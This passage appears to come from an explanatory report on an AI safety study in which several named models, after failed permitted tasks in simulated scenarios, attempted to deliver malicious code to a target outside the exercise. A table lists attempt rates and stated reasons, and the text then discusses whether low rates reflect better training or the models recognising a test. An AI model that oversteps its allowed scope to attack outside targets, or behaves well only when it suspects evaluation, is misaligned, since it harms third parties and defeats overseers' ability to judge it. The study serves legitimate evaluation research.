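### Different reasons for the same absence

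Järviniemi and colleagues therefore also wrote 100 new simulated scenarios, each beginning after several failed attempts at a permitted task. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise, and the main reason stated in its chain of thought when it did not.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main stated reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
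| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Mythos 5 made the attempt in most of its runs, so the incident was clearly not a fluke. In the last two rows, neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 ever attempted delivery, but if their stated reasons are right, an easier target might lead GPT-5.5 to try but not Opus 5.5. Two models can lack a behaviour equally often for different reasons. Stated reasons alone are weak evidence, especially given the findings about Mythos 5, but someone could test them by making the attack easier and measuring the rates again.

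The low rates of Anthropic's newer models also have two possible explanations. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to keep the model the same and vary how much each scenario looks like a test. More samples from the same scenarios would only make the rates more precise.
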